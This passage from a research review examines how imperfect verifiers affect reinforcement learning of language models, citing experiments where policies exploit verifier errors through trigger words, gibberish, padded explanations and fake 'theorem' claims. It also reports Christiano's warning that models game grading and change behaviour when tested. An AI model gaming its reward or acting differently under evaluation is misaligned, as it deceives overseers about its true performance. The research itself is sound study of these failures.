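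Huang and colleagues used verifiers of that sort, and one of their runs ended in the collapse into gibberish described earlier. Their policy started as Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model without further training. Each training step used 1,024 problems with eight answers each, and there was no penalty for moving far from the starting model. In most runs, a model-based verifier rechecked the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training questions to provide the gold reward.

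They built one of the verifiers themselves by having a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model judge answers to 1,000 questions, then fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. The fine-tuning produced the gains on hard answers reported earlier, so a developer choosing between the two versions on those figures would have picked the fine-tuned one.

The table shows the policies' scores after training with each second-stage verifier. General-verifier is another 1.5-billion-parameter model, which other researchers had trained to check answers. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks, on which the policy averaged 41.0 before training. The science score is for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on which the policy scored 36.4 before training.

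| Second-stage verifier | Static precision | Static TPR | Score after training on DeepscaleR (mathematics) | Score after training on Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | Score after training on WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | – | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| 1.5B model, not fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | – | – |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
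| General-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The collapse into gibberish happened on DeepscaleR. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward also began to exceed the gold reward on the other two datasets, after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on the science questions. On the science questions, the gap between the two rewards reached about 0.2, and the policy ended up slightly worse than before training. The mathematics scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they understate the damage, and the DeepscaleR score of 55.6 does not reflect the collapse at all.

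xVerify-3B is the verifier mentioned earlier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, a type known as discriminative. On the hard answers its precision was 0.90 and its true positive rate 0.78. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold reward throughout, and the policy was still at its best in the final steps.

These runs are good evidence against choosing a training reward on static accuracy alone, but weaker evidence that static accuracy predicts little about success in training. General-verifier had the best static scores in the table and produced the best policy on two of the three datasets. The verifier that failed was the least accurate of the three trained to check answers. With so few verifiers, the results support neither a reliable relationship between static accuracy and success in training nor the complete absence of one.

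The two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model were also given different prompts, which could explain some of the difference in their performance. The fine-tuned version's prompt included the original question along with the two answers to compare, while the other version's included only the answers.

After the training runs, Huang and colleagues tested the verifiers on 471 problems with 13 kinds of deliberately worthless answers. Across six representative kinds, the fine-tuned verifier accepted between 11% and 35% of the answers, and xVerify-3B accepted at most about 1%. But the version without fine-tuning, which the policy had not exploited during training, accepted between 5% and 26%. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find this verifier's flaws. If so, a verifier can have many errors that training never reaches, and a stronger policy might have exploited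 this one too. A training run without exploitation therefore doesn't prove that a verifier is safe.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, raised the concern with a wider public at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field, the worry is that training gives models an incentive to score highly rather than to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading as they become more complex. Christiano sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

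Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano said in the lectures that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants. If a generator behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its outputs in a static test are a poor sample of what the verifier will face later, even before any optimization against the verifier.

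In *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a long interview, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano still expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He has doubts about what happens after that because he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. These are an experienced researcher's forecasts, and the story of the deceived maintainer is one incident, so neither establishes how often verifiers fail.

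### What the view has still to show

The arguments so far show that optimization can make an accurate verifier unreliable. Measured accuracy is generally a poor guide to accuracy under optimization only if exploitable errors are common in the verifiers developers use and policies reach those errors in practice.

There is little evidence on how common exploitable false positives are. Gupta and Joshi suspect that static tests understate how often a policy will produce them, but acknowledge that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning. They also describe it as a hypothesis that errors shift during training for verifiers that compare an answer with a reference. The main support for this hypothesis is the study by Zhou and colleagues, whose judges had no reference answer and were not used in training. In robotics, Wan and colleagues found that researchers have hardly begun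 to study how far a policy can optimize against a learned verifier before the verifier's scores stop reflecting performance on the task.

A more detailed static test might also predict the results of training against a verifier better than a single accuracy figure does. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against seven deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact verifier scored every output. An audit of a verifier's errors predicted which of four outcomes its training run would have.

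Whether a policy finds a verifier's error depends partly on how many answers it samples, because training can reinforce only sampled answers. Huang and colleagues' policy wrote about 3.7 million answers in the roughly 450 steps before the two rewards diverged on DeepscaleR. Among that many answers, an error that appears once in a million would turn up about four times, even if training didn't make it more likely. An error that appears once in a billion would have about a 0.4% chance of turning up, unless training on other answers made it more likely.

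## The case that an imperfect verifier is good enough

Optimists about imperfect verifiers argue that, for training, a verifier only has to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. Training combines the verdicts on thousands or millions of answers, so it can succeed even if many of those verdicts are wrong, whereas a developer who relies on a single accepted answer needs that verdict to be right.

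### Why random errors weaken the signal without reversing it

Suppose a verifier accepts each correct answer with probability TPR and each wrong answer with probability FPR, and nothing else about an answer affects its chances. If a share c of a policy's answers are correct, then

average reward = c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR = FPR + J × c

where J = TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often. As long as J is positive and both rates stay fixed, the policy can raise its average reward only by answering correctly more often. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, also show that random errors multiply the expected training update by J, in a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) that does not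 divide by the standard deviation. The update gets smaller but keeps its direction.

For example, a verifier that reverses the right verdict 40% of the time has a TPR of 60%, an FPR of 40% and a J of 0.2. A policy that is right 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.48, and one that is right 50% of the time gets 0.50, so a ten-point improvement in accuracy adds two points of reward instead of the ten a perfect verifier would add. The average reward is still highest, at 0.60, when every answer is correct.

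This verifier would be nearly useless for picking out single answers to hard questions. If 5% of answers are correct, only 7% of the answers it accepts are correct. But a developer could train the policy to reproduce the accepted answers, then repeat the process with fresh verdicts. Each round would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, or 1.5. With unlimited samples, the share of correct answers would rise from 5% to 57% after eight rounds and 96% after fifteen.

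The earlier argument was that a policy with nothing left to learn can gain reward only through false positives. That argument also does not apply to random errors, because no kind of wrong answer passes more often than another.

### Three regimes

*Rate or Fate?* extends the argument to standard GRPO, where the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, with σ the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. In the simplest version of the model, if the policy answers a question wrongly a share w of the time and η is the learning rate, then

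rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

If J is positive, w shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, w has no tendency to rise or fall, and if J is negative, w grows until every answer is wrong. As long as J is positive, its size affects how fast the policy learns but not where w ends up. Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The exception in the model is questions that the policy never answers correctly, because training has no correct answers to reinforce.

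The accompanying experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly reversed the verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

| J | TPR | FPR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
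| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The results fit the three regimes well, and the collapse at a J of only −0.1 is striking. The runs do not test the claim about where training ends up, because they stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy policies were still well behind.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 also show that the speed of learning does not depend on J alone. For a question that the policy answers correctly 12.8% of the time, J/σ is about 2.3 times as large for the verifier that misses correct answers as for the one that accepts wrong ones. When correct answers are rare, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers accepts many more wrong answers than correct ones.

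Many developers penalize the policy for moving away from the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed penalty of this kind, random verifier errors strictly lower the final accuracy, by an amount that depends on the penalty's weight. For example, the original model might answer a question correctly 20% of the time, and the verifier might have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%. With a penalty weight of 1, their formula gives a final accuracy of about 50%, compared with 68% with a perfect verifier. With a weight of 0.1, both accuracies exceed 99.99%.

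### Experiments with random errors

The most quoted evidence that training tolerates verifier errors is *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025). Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the reward for every answer to a randomly chosen share of them. With rewards reversed on 40% of problems, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. Training collapsed at 50%, where J is zero.

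Lv and colleagues also tried rewarding phrases such as "First I need to", regardless of whether the answer was correct. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined because the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. They conclude that training mostly brings out reasoning the model had already learned, which would explain why rewarding a wrong answer does little harm if its reasoning is useful.

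That result also weakens their evidence about noisy verifiers. If training with a reward that contains no information about correctness can raise the score to 70.2%, the 72.0% reached with a noisy verifier may have little to do with the verifier's remaining accuracy. The model started at 5%, although the same model averaged 41% on six mathematics benchmarks in the experiments of Huang and colleagues described earlier. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from learning to present answers in the required form. Lv and colleagues also acknowledge that Llama-3.1-8B, which reasons less well, tolerated noise poorly.

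Plesner and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks and evaluating it on 90 others, scoring each program by the share of its tests that it passed. When they reversed the results for whole groups of answers, the average loss was about 2 points at a 30% error rate, and it grew substantially from 40%. They also report a loss within one point at rates up to 20%, but this finding is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They left one part of the reward free of errors, a penalty for failing to produce a block of code, so the model could learn to format its answers even when the verdicts were otherwise random.

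Reversing the rewards for a whole group of answers flips the sign of every advantage. At an error rate of 10%, nine groups push the policy the right way for every one that pushes it the wrong way. Lv and colleagues chose this kind of noise because they expected reversals of individual answers to do little more than slow learning. Plesner and colleagues instead found that individual reversals did more harm. At the same error rate, Qwen3 8B's best score was about 0.89 with group reversals and 0.86 with individual reversals, against 0.90 with clean rewards. They had only two runs for most of these settings, so the difference is uncertain. Individual reversals may do more harm because they can give equally good answers different rewards, which group reversals don't do.

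El Mansouri and colleagues also reversed verdicts one answer at a time, but most of the losses they measured were much larger. When the verifier had an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 80%, Qwen3-4B scored 39.5% on a mathematics benchmark, 12.8 points below its score with clean rewards. Across five models and several error rates, the losses ranged from 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B to 30.7 points for Llama-3.2-1B, whose verifier was the noisiest, with a J of 0.1.

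J was positive in every one of these runs, so under the theory, slow learning could be the explanation. But training budgets are limited, and a policy that would eventually catch up can still be much worse when training ends. Some of the variation may be chance, since Llama-3.2-3B lost less with the noisier of its two verifiers, and Llama-3.2-1B did better with noisy rewards and a statistical correction than with clean rewards.

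El Mansouri and colleagues then replaced the artificial noise with two existing reward models, whose error rates they estimated on correct answers and deliberately altered ones. One had a J of 0.46 and the other 0.59. The reward model with the higher J missed more correct answers (39% against 32%) but had far fewer false positives (2% against 22%). It produced the worse policy for both language models they trained. Llama-3.2-1B scored 52.5% with it and 64.0% with the other. Either J measured on altered answers was a poor estimate of J during training, or the errors had a structure that J does not capture.

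### Wrong reference answers

Random reversals are also a questionable model of how verifiers fail. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that most verifiers in use are deterministic, so they always give the same answer the same verdict. If the reference answer to a question is wrong, an answer-matching rule will reject the correct answer and accept the wrong one every time.

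Zhu and Kang re-examined a dataset that other researchers had used to argue that models learn almost as well from entirely incorrect reference answers. At least 16.4% of the supposedly incorrect answers were correct. After removing those, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. On MATH-500, it scored 9.0 points lower than the same model trained on clean data, and on harder competition problems it scored 8.5 to 10 points lower. Rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box worked at least as well as training it on the incorrect answers.

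They found a similar pattern with human errors. They corrected 372 of 600 examples from a training set for translating questions into database queries. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

These results are consistent with the calculation for random errors, which applies to each question separately. J can be well above zero when averaged over a dataset with some wrong references. But on a question whose reference is wrong, J is negative if the policy ever gives the wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and more training on that question makes the policy worse.

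The paper's title overstates the damage at realistic error rates. With 10% incorrect references, the loss was 1.5 points. Even with the database examples, 62% of which needed correction, the models stayed within about 12 points of their clean scores. A developer who can tolerate a loss of a point or two might reasonably call a verifier with 10% of this kind of error good enough.

### Models that improve under random rewards

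Much of the evidence from Qwen models is also hard to interpret. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. When a Qwen model trained with a noisy verifier improves on MATH-500, the verifier may therefore have contributed little to the gain.

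Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that clipping, which limits the size of each training update, can have the side effect of strengthening habits the model already has. Another is memorization. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the test, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math's starting score depends heavily on how the prompt asks for the answer, which changes how much any reward appears to improve it.

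The effect also occurs beyond Qwen and contaminated benchmarks. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model, though only on two kinds of logic task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the outcome depended sharply on whether the strings were accompanied by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Its explanation is that the prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

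The results of Lv and colleagues are the most doubtful in this section because they used a Qwen model and MATH-500, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) lists their method among those whose gains do not carry over to Llama or OLMo. Their results did collapse when 50% of the rewards were reversed, which shows that purely random rewards were not enough in their setting. *Rate or Fate?* also used a Qwen model, but it included a control with a J of zero, where rewards were coin tosses. Those rewards added only 0.6 points, so the larger gains at higher J must come mostly from the verifier's information. Plesner and colleagues got similar results at a 10% error rate with GLM4 9B, a model from another developer, although their coding tasks date from 2021 and are older than both models.

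### A natural test of the optimistic view

The strongest support comes from Zhang, who studied the errors of unit tests that developers actually use for training. These tests accept the same wrong program every time, so their errors do not average out as randomly reversed verdicts do. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance, including the rule that a held-out loss below 1.5 points would be acceptable. The 0.20-point loss mentioned earlier has a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points, which is within that limit.

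The bound rules out a large loss, but the gains from training were also small. Training on either set of tests improved held-out results by only about two to three points on one benchmark and less than two on the other, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the gain.

The false positives were also concentrated in a minority of tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the original model and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On tasks where this audit found false positives, they later made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. A closer inspection found that about half of all the false positives were truly wrong. Most of the others had failed because of defects in the extra tests, disagreements over conventions, or time limits.

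Zhang argues that training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. Untrained models produced most of the same wrong outputs, and the false positives shared no obvious trick. On one task, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. When correct and wrong programs for the same task both pass, they receive the same reward, so the reward does not push the policy toward the wrong ones.

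To see whether exploitation would emerge later, Zhang doubled training to 800 steps for two other models, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not grow in either model. The evidence is good for DeepSeek-Coder but weak for Llama, where the statistical test had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points. It is still unknown what flaws a more capable policy would find in the same program tests, or in tests of longer programs.

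### The assumption of constant error rates

The average reward is FPR + J × c, where c is the share of correct answers and J is the verifier's true positive rate (TPR) minus its false positive rate (FPR). A higher reward guarantees more correct answers only if TPR and FPR stay the same while the policy changes. If a verifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and the policy is right 40% of the time, the average reward is 0.42. If training then lowers the share of correct answers to 35% but raises the FPR to 20%, J falls only from 0.8 to 0.7, and the average reward rises to 0.445 even though the policy has become worse.

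*Rate or Fate?* allows both rates to vary over time and predicts improvement as long as J stays positive. But its model assumes that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely to pass at any given moment. A deterministic verifier violates this assumption. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in a hundred. Training removes the 99 that it rejects, so the FPR among the remaining wrong answers climbs from 1% towards 100%, and J falls towards zero, although the verifier has not changed. If training kept the ratio of correct answers to accepted errors constant, a policy that began 40% correct would still end up 98.5% correct. The outcome would be worse if accepted errors were easier for the policy to produce than correct answers.

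Experiments that reverse verdicts at random hold the error rates fixed, so they cannot show whether a real verifier's error rates would stay constant. Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with language-model judges that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score on the real tests peaked at 0.87, close to the 0.90 from clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65, while the reward from the judge kept rising.

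## The case that the kind of error matters more than its rate

Plesner and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge lowered the policy's best score by about 20 points, far more than most of their random reversals did. A third view is that such differences depend on whether the policy can learn to produce the answers that a verifier gets wrong. The optimists are mostly right if it cannot, but the pessimists may be right if it can.

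### Why a policy cannot learn a random error

Egashira and colleagues call a verifier's errors random if the chance of a mistaken verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. They call errors systematic if the chance also depends on another property of the question or answer, such as a keyword, format or length. Random error rates stay constant during training, but systematic error rates can change because the policy can learn to write more or fewer answers with that property.

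An equation from evolutionary biology shows why the difference matters. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply it to any trait s of an answer, for example s = 1 if the answer contains a certain word and s = 0 if it does not. Let ω be an answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Then

change in the average of s = covariance of ω and s

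In other words, a word becomes more common if training reinforces the answers that contain it more than the answers that don't.

Suppose that ω rises in proportion to an answer's expected reward. With random errors, the expected reward is TPR for every correct answer and FPR for every wrong one, so

covariance of expected reward and s = J × covariance of correctness and s

Random verifier errors weaken any existing link between a trait of an answer and being marked correct, but they don't create new links. Training reinforces a wrong answer that passes by luck, but similar answers are no more likely to pass next time than any other wrong answer. With a systematic error, the trait itself earns reward, so the policy can earn more by producing answers with that trait more often.

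A trait can also spread under a perfect verifier if it accompanies correct answers. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, where each question came with a hint attributed to a user, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test.

Errors in real verifiers may not be purely random even when no single trigger is visible. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that earlier noise studies assume independent errors. Gupta and Joshi report that it found a correlation of 0.53 between rule-based checkers' failures on eight answers to the same question, where independent failures would give zero. Part of this correlation may only reflect that some questions are harder than others.

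### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

The main evidence for the third view comes from experiments in which Egashira and colleagues added known errors to a perfect checker. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, so the true reward was available at every step. The models were trained with a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization for 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four answers per question.

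They describe four outcomes. In ideal training, the verifier makes almost no errors. In delayed training, the policy learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate. On a plateau, it improves but stops before reaching that accuracy, and in a collapse it gets worse. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on 500 new questions. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo scored 16.2%.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
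|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

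The false positive for "python" left Qwen at 0.6%, far below its starting score. The one for "Certainly" left it at 64.3%, about 21 points short of training with a perfect checker. By contrast, accepting a random half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's final score by only 3.4 points. "Delay" understates some of the OLMo results, though, since randomly rejecting half of its correct answers left it 13.5 points behind when training ended.

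Systematic false negatives usually did little harm, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay.

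A policy can plateau without losing any ability. The "Certainly" version of Qwen got at least one of sixteen attempts right on 90.0% of questions, close to the 91.0% for the version trained with a perfect checker. The "python" version did so on only 4.0%, compared with 86.2% for the untrained model.

The results were similar with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But they come from one narrow task and from errors much simpler than a typical judge's.

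### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

The single words "Certainly" and "python" each guarantee acceptance, so the rule itself doesn't explain why "python" was so much worse. Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to what the policy learned to write along with each word. It put "Certainly" at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote code that was never run, followed by a made-up output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

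They measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger. To calculate it, they score a group of answers with the perfect checker, convert the scores to advantages in the usual way, and average the advantages of the answers that contain the trigger. The result is positive if those answers are better than average and negative if they are worse.

Take eight answers to one question, two of them correct. With a perfect checker, the advantages are again +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Suppose that "Certainly" appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, and "python" in one wrong answer only:

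conditional advantage of "Certainly" = (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) / 3 = +0.96

conditional advantage of "python" = −0.58

A verifier that wrongly accepts "Certainly" and one that wrongly accepts "python" would get the same scores in a static test of these answers. Each accepts both correct answers and one of the six wrong ones, for a TPR of 100%, an FPR of 17% and an accuracy of 87.5%. But every answer the "Certainly" verifier rewards contains that word, so training spreads the word along with correct arithmetic. Once all answers contain it, they all earn the same reward and learning stops. With the "python" verifier, training reinforces two correct answers and one wrong one, and these compete with each other.

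The outcome of that competition depends on how common the trigger is at the start. If "python" appeared in four of the wrong answers instead of one, the verifier would reward four answers with the word and only two correct ones, and training would favour writing code over doing the sum.

To test both factors, Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 versions of OLMo3-7B, each with a different three-word trigger phrase. The table gives four examples.

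| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Correct at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that accompanied correct answers spread and led to a plateau, whether common or less common. Common phrases that accompanied wrong answers caused a collapse, while less common ones tended to fade. The phrase "Reason step by" is part of the question prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

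The two factors resemble the two pressures in Moya and colleagues' theory. Initial frequency roughly corresponds to self-reinforcement, and conditional advantage to leakage.

Conditional advantage and initial frequency have to be considered separately. Gupta and Joshi's simpler summary of the experiment is that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the two, but the four phrases do not fit that formula. "Let me verify" has a product of −0.008 and did almost no harm, while "add the first" has a product of +0.011 and ended at 72%.

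All the phrases in this test appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers, so the test cannot show what happens to a trigger that at first appears in only one answer in a thousand or a million.

How reliably a trigger works also matters. When "python" triggered acceptance only 80% of the time, training was slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the error. A correct answer always passes, so training reinforces it more strongly than a wrong answer that passes half the time.

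### A smaller error region that did more harm

When the verifier accepted answers close to the right value, training plateaued. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors, keeping only those above the right value or only those below it. This lowered the verifier's initial false positive rate, but training went worse, especially for OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 1,000 and the verifier accepts anything from 900 to 1,100. A policy whose answers scatter by up to 50 either side of the value it aims for can always pass by aiming for 1,000. The reward gives it no incentive to become more precise or to aim away from the right answer. If the verifier accepts only 1,000 to 1,100, the same policy passes about half the time when it aims for 1,000 and always when it aims for 1,050, so the reward favours consistent overestimates.

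The comparison is a clear counterexample to ranking verifiers by false positive rate, because the one-sided verifier makes only some of the errors that the two-sided one makes. Removing some of a verifier's errors can therefore make it worse to train against if the remaining errors all push the policy in the same wrong direction.

### Occasional use of a perfect checker

A developer might have a perfect checker that is too resource-intensive to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use would be enough. When they used it once every ten steps, training that would otherwise have plateaued was mostly just delayed. With the "python" trigger, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a perfect check every second step.

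In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer, so its steps gave no training signal, and the policy learned only from the perfect checker. That is enough to prevent a plateau, because the flawed verifier's steps do no damage. In a collapse, those steps reinforce bad arithmetic, and the one step in ten that uses the perfect checker cannot undo the damage.

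### A synthesis of 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi apply the distinction between random and systematic errors to the wider literature. Their main finding is that the structure of a verifier's errors determines what kind of effect they have on training, while the error rate determines how large that effect is. They distinguish random errors, false positives that the policy can trigger, and systematic errors that it cannot trigger. Errors of the last kind either reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. They add that the policy's existing behavior determines whether it finds an exploitable error, and that the training budget and any penalty for diverging from the original model determine whether a delay becomes a lasting loss.

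Differences in the kind of error and in the training setup explain some apparent contradictions. Plesner and colleagues studied randomly reversed verdicts, while Zhu and Kang studied wrong reference answers, and they reached opposite conclusions about noise. El Mansouri and colleagues measured large losses in runs with a fixed budget and a penalty for moving away from the original model, whereas the theory that predicts full recovery assumes neither.

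Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of rewards, although J was still 0.4 and *Rate or Fate?* predicts only slower learning in that case. Gupta and Joshi also leave open whether developers should choose verifiers for high precision or high J.

The evidence behind the synthesis is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and the policies rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters. Several central results rest on one random seed or one pairing of policy and judge. The studies also differ so much that Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of effects, not their size. The synthesis is also not fully independent of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, which supplied its main distinction and were one of four starting points for the literature search.

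Gupta and Joshi's categories also risk being circular. They call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They class the errors that Zhang studied in unit tests as unexploitable, partly because those errors did not grow during training. But a developer choosing a verifier needs to tell exploitable errors from unexploitable ones before training starts.

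### Predicting the outcome before training

Egashira and colleagues are pessimistic about prediction from average error rates, but their two factors are hard to use in practice. Someone can calculate conditional advantage before training only if they already know the trigger and have correct labels for a sample of the policy's answers.

Testing the verifier alone would not be enough, because an error's effect also depends on the model being trained. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, it never wrote "python", so the most destructive error in the original experiment had no effect. But accepting nearly correct answers, which had only caused a plateau before, now caused a collapse at all but the strictest tolerance.

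The best evidence that prediction is possible comes from Lyu, Zhao and Qin's *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026). They tested seven language-model judges on 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each kind, they multiplied its share of the policy's answers by the chance that the judge would accept it. The product, which they call exposure, is the expected number of such answers rewarded in each training step.

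In one test, the policy learned two kinds of worthless answer during fine-tuning. The first, which claimed that an advanced algorithm had confirmed the answer, made up 2% of the fine-tuning examples, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The second, which claimed that unspecified theorems proved the answer, made up 1%, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. At those frequencies, a step of 256 answers would contain about 3.1 rewarded answers of the first kind and 2.3 of the second. The policy exploited the first kind before the second, even though the judge accepted the second at a higher rate.

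In all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited a judge, the kind of answer that took over first had the highest exposure. It had the highest false positive rate in only six. Lyu and colleagues also measured how well each score separated exploited kinds of answer from the rest, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. Exposure scored 0.974 and the false positive rate for each kind scored 0.937, so testing the judge alone on each kind of answer already predicted exploitation well. Low overall accuracy scored 0.379, which is worse than chance, but a single accuracy figure per judge cannot distinguish between kinds of answer to the same judge.

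The evidence comes from a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers originally took any of the 14 forms. Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune it to produce these answers, and without that fine-tuning it exploited nothing in 300 training steps. Their method also cannot cover a trick that nobody thought to test. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of four runs designed so that exposure and false positive rate pointed to different worthless answers, the policy had switched from the first answer to the other by the end.

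All 14 kinds of answer are worthless, so these runs do not test whether conditional advantage helps with prediction. They also suggest that no single frequency threshold applies everywhere. About two rewarded answers per step of 256 were enough for an exploit to take over, but the phrase "let me verify" faded in Egashira and colleagues' experiment even though about 15 answers would have contained it in a step of the same size.

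*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* audited flawed verifiers on a task where the policy had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. An exact program could determine which facts had mattered. Before training, the audit measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. Predicting the type of outcome required a short trial run as well as these measurements. For example, a verifier that ignored irrelevant facts scored explanations too high, and the policy learned to pad its explanations with such facts.

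The audit did not reliably predict the size of the damage. In the original experiment, padding left the true score about 0.22 points lower than an exact verifier did, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In ten repeat runs with other software and settings, the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10. The original experiment is also some evidence against the view that the kind of error matters more than its rate, because random noise did about as much damage as padding. The true score started at 0.73 and rose to 0.87 on average with an exact verifier. It fell to 0.67 and 0.64 in the two runs with padding, and to 0.68 and 0.65 with random noise in 15% of the verifier's readings of individual facts.

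Zhang's audit of unit tests had a similar limit. Its ranking of tasks correlated at 0.80 with the false positives that training later rewarded, but it could not show how little harm those false positives would do.

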